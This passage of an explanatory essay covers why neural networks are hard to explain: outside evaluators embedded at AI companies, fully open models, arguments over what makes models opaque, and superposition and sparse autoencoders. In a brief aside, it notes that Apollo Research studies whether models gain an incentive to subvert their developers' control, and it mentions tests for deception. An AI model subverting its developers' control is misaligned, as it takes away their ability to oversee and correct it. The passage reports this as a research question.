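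OpenAI announced a more limited scheme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations involved as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with rules about what they may access and a right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception.

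The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the scheme but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. There is no agreed standard for judging either company. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has yet settled what such evaluators should be able to see or how they should report.

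Access is also of little use to people who don't know what to look for. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including knowledge of how tests of a model can mislead. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR arrangement, according to EconoTimes. The technical illiteracy Burrell describes can therefore affect good programmers as well as the general public, since a programmer who has never evaluated a language model might learn little from six months in Anthropic's offices.

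Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company itself does. Even if it succeeds completely, the evaluators will know only as much as the company, which may not be enough. Apollo Research, for example, wants to find out whether training gives OpenAI's models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI can't settle this by handing over a document. When it worked with Apollo on related questions, the two had to run experiments.

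### Models with nothing withheld

If secrecy and lack of expertise were the whole problem, experts could easily explain a model whose developers had published everything. Such models exist, but they are rare. Most "open" models, like Kimi K3, are only open-weight, and their developers may withhold the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla checked in August 2026 came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. But it also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of its national language model.

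An earlier set of models shows more clearly what full disclosure makes possible. In *Pythia* (2023), Stella Biderman, Hailey Schoelkopf and colleagues released sixteen language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on public text, in the same order for every model, and saved 154 snapshots of each one during training. Other researchers can therefore reconstruct what text a model had been trained on by each snapshot and see how the model had changed.

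Biderman and colleagues used this to investigate memorisation. They found that the order in which a model read its training text made little difference to what it memorised. They also found that the larger models answered arithmetic and trivia questions more accurately when the relevant terms appeared more often in the training text, a pattern that emerged only after nearly half of the training. They could not have done this study on a model whose training data was secret.

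These results help explain why a model gets one question right and another wrong, but the explanation is far from complete. They don't show what calculation a model performs when it multiplies two numbers, or why the pattern appeared in the larger models and not in the smaller ones, even though the weights that contain the answer were public all along.

*OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, takes the idea further for OLMo, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their tool searches trillions of tokens of training text and, within seconds, finds passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word. This can show a user that a suspicious claim appeared in a forum post the model was trained on. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. If a model says that Paris is the capital of France, the tool may find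 many documents containing the same statement, but it doesn't show which of them influenced the answer or how the network stores the fact.

Fully open models are an imperfect test, because they are usually smaller than the leading closed models and fewer people study them. But their smaller size makes the result more telling, since a smaller model should be easier to explain. The leading companies may have better private methods, but publishing those would only help with whatever the companies have managed to explain. Secrecy may also prolong the opacity it doesn't cause, because outside researchers can't examine the inside of a model without its weights.

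The answer depends on the system and on the question. Secrecy may account for nearly all of the opacity of COMPAS, but not of a large neural network. Suppose a hospital buys a network that classifies moles, and a doctor wants to know whether the training photographs included enough patients with dark skin. The company can tell her or publish the photographs. It can also tell her whether any of the test photographs were in the training set. If she doesn't know how far to trust a result of "probably melanoma", a short course in statistics and some published error rates would help. But if she asks why the network gave that result for a particular mole, even a degree in machine learning and access to every weight, line of code and photograph would leave her knowing only about as much as the engineers who built the network, who can't answer the question either.

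## Which property of a network makes its answers hard to explain?

When even the engineers who built a network can't explain its answers, people usually blame some property of the network. It has too many parameters, or it works with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no facts, or it isn't linear, or the units inside it don't stand for anything. In 2024 Anders Søgaard set out to check which of these properties would be enough, by itself, to make a model inference-opaque, so that experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, a certain input leads to a certain output. (He traces training-opacity to a fifth property, learning from small batches of data in sequence.)

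Søgaard takes a model that people already consider transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model has become opaque. He thinks it would be misleading to remove one property from a deep network and see whether the network becomes clear, because other properties may also make it opaque. Similarly, shortening the sentences in a book won't make it easy to read if its topic is also hard.

He starts with two kinds of model, a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. His example tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, which is the rule for the staircase lamp with colours and shapes in place of switches. The Naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class and multiplies the results. Suppose "free" appears in 30% of spam emails and 3% of other emails, and "meeting" appears in 2% of spam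 and 10% of other emails. "Free" multiplies the odds of spam by ten and "meeting" divides them by five, so if spam and other emails are equally common, an email with both words is twice as likely to be spam as not.

### Adding one property at a time

To test whether size can make a model opaque, Søgaard imagines a decision tree with a million nested conditions and a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters. He expects many machine learning researchers to insist that the classifier is still transparent because they can look at one word at a time. He responds with the example of classifying film reviews. In a 50-word review, four positive words may outweigh two negative ones, and a person can keep that explanation in mind. In a 100-word review, it may be eight against four. As reviews get longer, the deciding words become too many for anyone to hold in short-term memory, and often no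 shorter list would explain the result. He concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity.

Continuity is not what makes a network's answers hard to explain. People may find categories easier to reason about than quantities, but a small Naive Bayes classifier is transparent even though it works with probabilities. A decision tree that splits on whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15 is also easy to follow. If Søgaard is right, restricting a network's weights to two values would not make it easy to understand.

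Nonlinearity doesn't explain the difficulty either, since decision trees are nonlinear and still easy to understand. Søgaard also gives an easily understood nonlinear version of Naive Bayes. He takes a classifier that estimates how likely a product review is to be positive, and uses it to find opinionated reviews by picking those with a very high or very low probability.

The step that turns negative sums into zero, which engineers call a ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), is simple as well. Søgaard compares it to a tax that applies only above a threshold. He then puts two threshold steps in a row:

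- If *x* is above 30, *f* = 3*x* + 4. Otherwise *f* = *x*.
- If *f* is above 15, *g* = 4*f* + 3. Otherwise *g* = *x*.

| *x* | *f* | *g* | Rule for this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | up to 15, *g* = *x* |
| 20 | 20 | 83 | above 15 and up to 30, *g* = 4*x* + 3 |
| 40 | 124 | 499 | above 30, *g* = 12*x* + 19 |

These steps aren't quite ReLUs, because *g* jumps from 15 to about 63 as *x* passes 15, and a ReLU is continuous. If anything, the jumps make the function harder to follow. Two steps give three short rules, about as many as a small decision tree has. Søgaard admits that a long sequence of such steps would be hard to follow, but he attributes that to the sequence's length, which is a form of size.

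The last property is what Søgaard calls instrumentality, the network's reliance on parameters without a fixed meaning. A question in a decision tree is about a known feature, such as colour, but nobody has said what a hidden unit represents. Søgaard suggests treating the unit as shorthand for a combination of inputs. Mass, for example, is volume times density, but asking about mass doesn't make a small decision tree harder to understand. He also points to clustering methods, which people generally consider transparent even though they sort data into unnamed groups.

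This verdict is less convincing than the others, because mass is a combination of volume and density that people already understand. A hidden unit might instead compute 0.7 times the volume minus 2.3 times the density. Anyone could do that calculation, but they might have trouble saying what the result measures.

Søgaard reports finding no small inference-opaque models in the literature, and he proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exist. He doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only source of opacity, since someone could always suggest another property to test.

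### Large models that people can still inspect

If the tree with a million leaves is balanced, it takes only twenty yes-or-no questions to reach any leaf, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. An expert who wants to know why the tree gave a certain output can list the twenty answers that led there. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the length of the paths through it, though he also thinks a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The expert can't take in the whole tree, so whether it is inference-opaque depends on how much of it she has to grasp to say "in general" why it gave an output.

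Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three degrees to which a person can understand a model. A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is intelligible if she can inspect it, even if not all at once, and merely tractable if she can only write out the operations. He attributes the difference to linearity. A small linear model is fathomable, and a large one is still intelligible because only the limits of human memory and attention keep a person from grasping it all at once. He considers deep networks opaque in a different way, since nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs.

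Søgaard replies with a tiny decision tree that takes the probability from a small Naive Bayes classifier and returns "confident" if it is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The tree is nonlinear, so by Zerilli's criterion it should be neither fathomable nor intelligible, yet a child could use it. Søgaard adds that people can generally translate deep networks into decision trees, so he doesn't see why only one of the two should be open to inspection, unless the difference is size. Zerilli's own classification has a similar problem, because he lists random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible, though both combine the results of many trees and are also nonlinear.

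A linear model can be easy to read and still misrepresent the data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares a linear model with boosted trees on mortality data, in a case where only age and body mass index should matter. When the researchers made the true relationship moderately nonlinear, the linear model began to use irrelevant features. Its weights were still easy to read, but they would have misled anyone trying to learn what affected the outcome.

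So Søgaard seems to be right that nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque. But his tiny tree has hardly any interacting inputs, so it doesn't address Zerilli's remark about them.

### Counting the interactions

In a linear model, changing an input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so a person can learn the effect from one weight. In the lamp network, the effect of the top switch depends on the bottom one. With twenty switches, the effect of flipping one could depend on which of 524,288 possible settings the other nineteen were in.

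The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Weights in a linear model | Possible pairs | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 50 million | about 167 billion |

Even a black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels gives a network 10,000 inputs. The mole network doesn't have to use most combinations of these inputs, but its engineers don't know in advance which ones it uses. Intuition helps little because people can picture how two or three quantities depend on each other, but not ten thousand.

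Counting linear pieces gives a similar result. The output of a ReLU network is a plain weighted sum of its inputs as long as the same units stay above zero. When a unit switches on or off, the output follows a different sum. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute 2 max(0, *x*) − 4 max(0, *x* − ½) for a number *x* between 0 and 1. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0. Feeding that output into a second copy of the network gives a zigzag with four straight pieces. Ten copies in a row have only 20 hidden units but produce 1,024 pieces. An input of 0.3 then gives a final output of 0.8, while an input of 0.301 gives 0.224.

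This also weakens Søgaard's argument from translation. A decision tree that gives a separate formula for each piece would need 1,024 leaves to replace those 20 units. The network and the tree compute the same function, but a person would have far more to inspect in the tree.

### Units that nobody has given a meaning

Florian Boge thinks that missing meaning is a separate source of opacity, and that it makes deep networks opaque in a way that other models are not. He contrasts the equation for an oscillation that gradually dies down with a small network that computes "exclusive or", as the lamp network does. Every symbol in the equation stands for something, such as the position of a weight on a spring, friction or, when a chemist uses the same equation, the concentration of a substance. In the network, scientists decide what the inputs and output mean, but they leave the weights as numbers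 for training to adjust.

Boge acknowledges that researchers have matched units in some image networks to edges or colours. But he argues that models are tools that thinking people use, so a network contains no model of its own for scientists to discover unless they have built a meaning into it. In his view, interpreting the network can at most point them towards a new model.

Søgaard doubts that any of this is special to deep networks. Scientists often use variables they can't observe directly, and several other learning methods build internal variables that nobody has named. One is the online random forest, which updates a collection of decision trees as new data arrive. Small online random forests are still transparent. People also attribute inference-opacity to methods other than neural networks, such as stacked ensembles, which feed the predictions of several models into another model.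 So if Boge's what-opacity exists only in deep networks, it must differ from inference-opacity.

These examples count against Boge's claim of uniqueness, but they are weaker evidence that missing meaning is harmless. It takes a minute or two to work out what the lamp network's two unlabeled hidden units do, but doing the same for a network with billions of weights could take researchers years.

### Properties that matter together

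Søgaard anticipates the objection that deep networks are opaque because they have all these properties at once. He replies, first, that not all deep networks have them all, since some have no nonlinear step and others use only two-valued parameters. Size, instrumentality and incremental training are always present, but he says that other methods share these and still count as transparent, again citing online random forests. Second, he repeats that he knows of no small model that is opaque, whatever its other properties.

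The first answer is hard to reconcile with his verdict on size. If a large online random forest is transparent, size isn't sufficient for opacity. If only small ones are transparent, the other properties don't cause opacity without size, but they might still make it much worse in a large model. His test can't determine whether they do, because it adds one property at a time to a small model. Finding out would require comparing large models that differ in the other properties.

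Nonlinearity can prevent a large network from being reduced to a much smaller formula. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 300 units each, and one output. It has 840,300 weights, not counting the biases. Without the nonlinear step, all those layers would amount to a single weighted sum with 100 weights and a constant. With the nonlinear step, they can't be reduced to that sum. Nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model opaque, since a small decision tree is nonlinear but still easy to follow.

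### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has studied models that should be easy to explain if Søgaard's hypothesis is right. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The researchers spent the most time on a group of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

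The smallest of the three networks the researchers discuss has 10 parameters, takes lists of two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000. They divided the possible inputs into six regions where the network is linear and checked each one. From this they calculated an error rate very close to the measured one. The next network has 32 parameters, takes lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and they think they now understand this network more or less fully.

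The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this network has too many to check individually. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One of them roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other eleven have denser connections, and ARC could not turn its partial understanding into a good account of the network's accuracy. Others have since described more of the units, but not yet completely.

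ARC sets a high standard. It asks for an estimate of a network's accuracy, derived from the network's structure, that is at least as good as testing random inputs with the same amount of computation. Søgaard asks only that experts can say why, in general, an input leads to an output, and "it keeps track of several maximums and compares them" might be a start. So the 432-parameter network doesn't clearly refute him. Its parameters would fit on one page, but so would those of a spam filter with 432 word weights, and it would be easy to say how that filter responds when a sender deletes a word. The number of parameters therefore can't explain why the network is harder to explain than the filter.

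### Many parameters and a short description

A network can also have many parameters and a simple explanation. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle the trading firm published, a network with about 2,500 linear layers that returned 0 for almost any text. A student named Alex tried to solve it as a system of equations, but his software couldn't finish even after he cut the number of nodes from about 2 million to 75,000. Then he noticed that the layer widths repeated a pattern 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a procedure that turns a text into a kind of fingerprint. He tried the common ones and found that the network computed MD5 and returned 1 only if the text's fingerprint matched a stored one.

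That sentence explains why the text "vegetable dog" produces 0. It doesn't reveal which text produces 1, because MD5 is hard to reverse, so Alex had to try pairs of English words until one matched. The sentence also wasn't entirely true, because a bug its designers hadn't known about made the network deviate from MD5 for texts of more than 32 characters.

Perhaps, then, "size" should mean the length of the shortest adequate description instead of the number of parameters. This fits Søgaard's advice to reduce opacity by summarising large networks with much smaller models, since no summary would help if only the original parameter count mattered. He also points out that removing 19 out of every 20 parameters from a network with a million would leave 50,000, still too many to understand.

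But the new reading makes his claim harder to test. Before Alex guessed the answer, he had no way of knowing that a short description existed, and there is no general method for finding the shortest one. The designers had also built a known procedure into the network by hand, whereas a trained network may have no short description. The word "adequate" is also a problem. The Game of Life shows that a description can be short and correct and still not be enough. If "adequate" means "good enough for people to understand the model", the claim is almost true by definition.

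### What people manage in experiments

Søgaard relies on his own judgement, and that of other researchers, about which models are easy to follow. A few experiments have measured it. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to run small models by hand and then say what the model would do if one input changed slightly. The models had between two and five inputs, and the neural networks had only three units in a hidden layer. The questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give 50%. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple check and said they had tried their best:

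| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

On the second task, chance could explain the accuracy of people given a neural network. This suggests that a small model can be opaque, though the participants were members of the public and some may not have understood the instructions. The networks also required more operations than the other models, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effect of model type. People took longer when a model required more operations, but the trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose.

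Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, kept the type of model fixed. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Each group got a model with either two features or eight, and either saw its weights or didn't. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

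People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, although most would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it set the price far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights were worse at correcting this mistake, and those who saw all eight weights did worst overall. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the layout was unusual, and the disadvantage disappeared. A linear model with eight weights is very small by machine learning standards, and Zerilli would presumably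 call it fathomable.

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without saying how it worked. After some practice, the participants predicted which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time when the algorithm followed a single idea that came easily to mind and applied it much as they would, and 54% of the time otherwise.

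The number of parameters made little difference to how well people predicted the rankings. They did well when posts were ranked by writing quality, although the scores came from GPT-4o, a large language model. The short, familiar description "ranks posts by how well they are written" was enough for most predictions. People did badly when posts were ranked by the number of first-person pronouns, which a few lines of code can count, because they rarely thought to look for pronouns.

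But it doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave a particular post a high score, and Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model's errors often requires knowledge of its internals. People can also make correct predictions without having found the right rule. About 8% of the participants scored 80% or more with largely or entirely mistaken ideas about the algorithm. One was right 87% of the time by favouring posts with fewer words, although the algorithm was using likes, retweets and views.

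## Why do single neurons not stand for single concepts?

Researchers would like to understand large networks one unit at a time, as is easy to do with the lamp network. Neuroscientists studied the brain this way for about a century, with some success. They found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving objects, such as flies, and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

Some neurons in artificial networks do stand for single concepts, such as the ones that track quotation marks. Many others respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. One neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier from Google, responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.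 If the cat-and-car neuron is active, nobody can tell from that neuron alone whether the photograph shows a cat or a car.

### Concepts spread over several units

The information may still be in the network, spread over several units. Barez and colleagues trace this idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986, which described how a pattern of activity across many units can represent a concept. This is a distributed representation. Here is a very small one, with two units that can take negative values:

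| Photograph shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1 | 1 |
| a car | 1 | −1 |
| a cat and a car | 2 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 is polysemantic, and unit 2 is not much easier to interpret. But half the sum of their activations is 1 when there is a cat and 0 otherwise, and half the difference does the same for cars.

The two activations define a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. "Cat" is a direction diagonally up and "car" is a direction diagonally down. Because these directions are perpendicular, they don't interfere with each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a 45-degree rotation turns a code with one feature per unit into one that mixes features in each unit, without losing any information. (A feature is a property of the input, such as "shows a cat" or "is written in French".)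 A polysemantic neuron may therefore only mean that researchers are looking along the wrong axes.

Researchers could look for the right rotation and then read the features off one by one, unless the network stores more features than it has units.

### More features than dimensions

Suppose a layer has *m* units and the network represents *d* features in it. Write *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on for the values of the features, with 0 for a feature that is absent, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for their directions. If each feature adds its own direction to the layer in proportion to its value, the activations are

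$$h = Wf = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

where *W* is the table of numbers that has the directions as its columns. The assumption that networks represent concepts in this way is known as the linear representation hypothesis.

To read feature 1 from the layer, one can multiply *h* by *w*₁, entry by entry, and add up the products. If all directions have length 1, the result is

$$w_1 \cdot h = f_1 + (w_1 \cdot w_2)\,f_2 + (w_1 \cdot w_3)\,f_3 + \dots$$

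The number *w*₁ · *w*₂ measures how much two directions overlap. If they are perpendicular, it is zero and only *f*₁ is left. But a space of *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions that are all perpendicular to one another. When *d* is larger than *m*, some directions must overlap, so a reading of one feature also picks up others, which is called interference. Superposition means that a network stores features along overlapping directions and that their values can still be recovered to a good approximation.

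For example, a model can represent three features in two dimensions by pointing their directions to the corners of an equilateral triangle, so each pair overlaps by −½. A ReLU then turns negative readings into zero.

| Active features | Readings of features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the result is exactly right. When two are active, the readings show the correct features at half their strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the layer looks the same as it would for an empty input, so no procedure could tell the two cases apart.

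No arrangement of three directions in a plane has less total overlap than the triangle. In the general bound given by Shi and colleagues, the squared overlaps of *d* directions in *m* dimensions add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*, counting each pair in both orders. For the triangle this bound is 1.5, which equals the sum of the squares of its six overlaps of −½. A layer with thousands of units, however, has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

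### Two features in one dimension

Interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each of them is usually absent. Shi and colleagues work this out for the smallest possible case, one activation that has to store two features. Say *f*₁ is 1 if a passage of text mentions chess, *f*₂ is 1 if it mentions whales, and each happens in 1% of passages, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions:

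$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

So chess gives 1, whales give −1, and most passages give 0. To recover the features, a decoder with a ReLU takes max(0, *h*) for chess and max(0, −*h*) for whales. It goes wrong only when a passage mentions both, because then *h* is 0 and it misses both. That happens once in 10,000 passages. If *p* is the probability of each feature, the share of a feature's variance that the decoder accounts for is

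$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For *p* = 1% this is 0.99, and for *p* = 10% it is still 0.89.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply *h* by a number and add a constant, does much worse. Its best estimate for chess is *h*/2 + 0.01. This gives 0.51 for a passage about chess, where the right value is 1, and −0.49 for a passage about whales, where it is 0. The estimate leaves half of the variance unexplained, and making the features rarer doesn't help, because a linear decoder can't set negative values to zero.

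This also suggests why training might favour superposition. If a network used its one dimension only for chess and always predicted no whales, its average squared error would be 0.01. Sharing the dimension between chess and whales reduces the error to 0.0002, fifty times less. The advantage shrinks as the features become more common, and disappears when each is present half the time.

The width a larger layer needs depends mainly on *k*, the number of features active at once. If one linear readout has to work for every combination of *k* active features, the width must grow nearly with *k*². Sparse optimisation, which searches for a few features that together would produce the observed activations, can succeed with a width proportional to *k* log(*d*/*k*), where *d* is the total number of features. Going from 10 active features to 20 would therefore roughly quadruple the width needed for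 a linear readout, but only double it for sparse optimisation. The total number of features matters much less because it affects the width only through a logarithm, so in principle a layer can store exponentially many features if few are active at a time.

So a feature may still be present even if a linear readout detects it poorly. These results also assume that the person reading the layer already knows the directions, which nobody does in a trained network.

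### From toy models to large ones

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of features, *f*, into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. The output was ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wf* + *b*), where *W* maps each feature to a direction in the narrower layer, *W*ᵀ reads the features back along the same directions, and *b* is a bias. They varied how rare and important the features were. The networks gave some features their own dimension, stored others along shared directions and dropped the rest. The shared directions often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

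Storing features is easier than computing new ones from them, and the evidence that networks learn to compute in superposition is more mixed. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 hidden units that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found that it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50, which suggested that individual units were helping to compute more than one feature. A year later, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up also mixed the features linearly, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then got a network to compute in superposition on the version without mixing, by using a loss that punishes large errors more heavily than squared error does.

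In all these experiments, researchers chose the features themselves, so they could check what happened to them. No one has a list of the features in a large language model, so superposition there remains a hypothesis, though some indirect evidence supports it. One toy model predicts that the loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of a layer. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 in open language models, compared with the predicted 1. But they treated tokens as the features and examined only the last step, which turns activations into predictions of the next token.

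Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition because they have other possible causes, such as rotation. Lecomte and colleagues described another in 2024 that can occur even when a layer has enough units to give each feature its own. Random starting weights may associate several features with the same unit, and a training penalty on activity can then keep them there. Shi and colleagues write that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

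People are also quick to see a meaning where there may be none. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences that most strongly activated a given unit in BERT, an older language model from Google. The participants saw a common pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions and 14% of random collections of sentences. One unit seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three collections of text.

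### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, and only a few are active at once, it should be possible to work backwards from a model's activations to the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's chatbot models at the time. The procedure goes like this:

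1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations *x* at one place in the network, for every token.
2. For each of a large number of candidate features, compute an activation *a*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ), where training will adjust the numbers in *e*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ.
3. Rebuild the recorded activations as a sum of directions, x̂ = *b* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + …, where training will also adjust the directions *v*ᵢ and the constant *b*.
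4. Adjust all these numbers by gradient descent to reduce the loss below.
5. Look at the texts that activate each candidate most strongly, and try to describe what they have in common.

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert v_i \rVert$$

The first part of the loss measures how badly the sum matches the original activations. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the *a*ᵢ to zero. The researchers choose λ, which sets the balance between the two.

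Anthropic's earlier study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model and extracted more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and statements about nutrition.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million candidate features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code, or deception. When the researchers raised or lowered a feature's activation, the model's answers changed in ways that fitted the feature's description. This is better evidence than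 a pattern in the examples that activate a feature most strongly, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does.

These results are the main reason to think that a large model contains many parts that people can understand, and that these parts are directions rather than single neurons. The evidence has become less encouraging on a separate question, whether the listed features are the model's own or products of the method used to find them.

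### Split and absorbed features

A larger autoencoder often replaces one feature with several narrower ones. These may reflect finer distinctions in the model, but splitting can also lower the loss when there are no finer distinctions to find. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with exactly two underlying features, in which a set of 1,000 randomly constructed candidate features achieved a lower loss than the best set of two. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Makelov and colleagues also found a single yes-or-no property spread over at least ten features, and people couldn't see what distinguished them.

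Features can also develop gaps. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that was active for words beginning with S, but not for "short". A separate feature for "short" represented its first letter instead. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, while switching off any other feature made little difference.

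The penalty on activity explains why this can happen. The word "short" always begins with S, so representing the word and its first letter separately takes two active features. If the direction for "short" also includes the part that means "begins with S", one active feature is enough. In the simplified case that Shi and colleagues work through, this cuts the penalty from 2 to 1 and leaves the reconstruction perfect. Anyone who looked only at the texts that activate the S feature would see only words beginning with S, and would not learn that the feature stays inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues found such absorption in up to about 35% of the cases they tested, though these covered only first letters and the rate depends on thresholds they set by hand.

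Some features may span more than one direction. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder that looks for one direction at a time may split such a circle into separate pieces.

### Different runs, different features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so researchers can repeat it with a different start and compare the resulting features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3 8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With 131,000 candidate features, two runs shared only 30%. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

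Agreement varies a lot with the method and the size of the autoencoder. When Leask and colleagues compared two runs with only 3,072 candidates, 94% of the features in one run had a close match in the other.

The features that fail to reappear may also matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable features contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial details of the text, and each has little effect. Together, though, they cover much the same region of the space in every run, just as two different pairs of perpendicular arrows can correctly describe the same plane. The disagreement between runs is therefore less alarming for the model as a whole, but a researcher who has described one unstable feature may have described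 something that the next run won't contain.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Adding more candidate features has limited benefit. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the 34 million features were "dead", meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from results for Gemma 2 9B that about 19% of the variance would remain unexplained however many features were added, though a different method might do better.

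Some of the missing part is systematic rather than noise. Engels and colleagues could predict some of it from the activations, and larger autoencoders tended to fail on the same passages as smaller ones.

The percentage is also a poor guide to what matters, because activations can vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect the output. In one model, an autoencoder used 593 features to represent a single direction that had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token.

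### Almost as good with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests could detect an autoencoder that had learned very little. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, packed into 100 dimensions. Three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of these features, almost all of them common ones, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth found 43% of the features.

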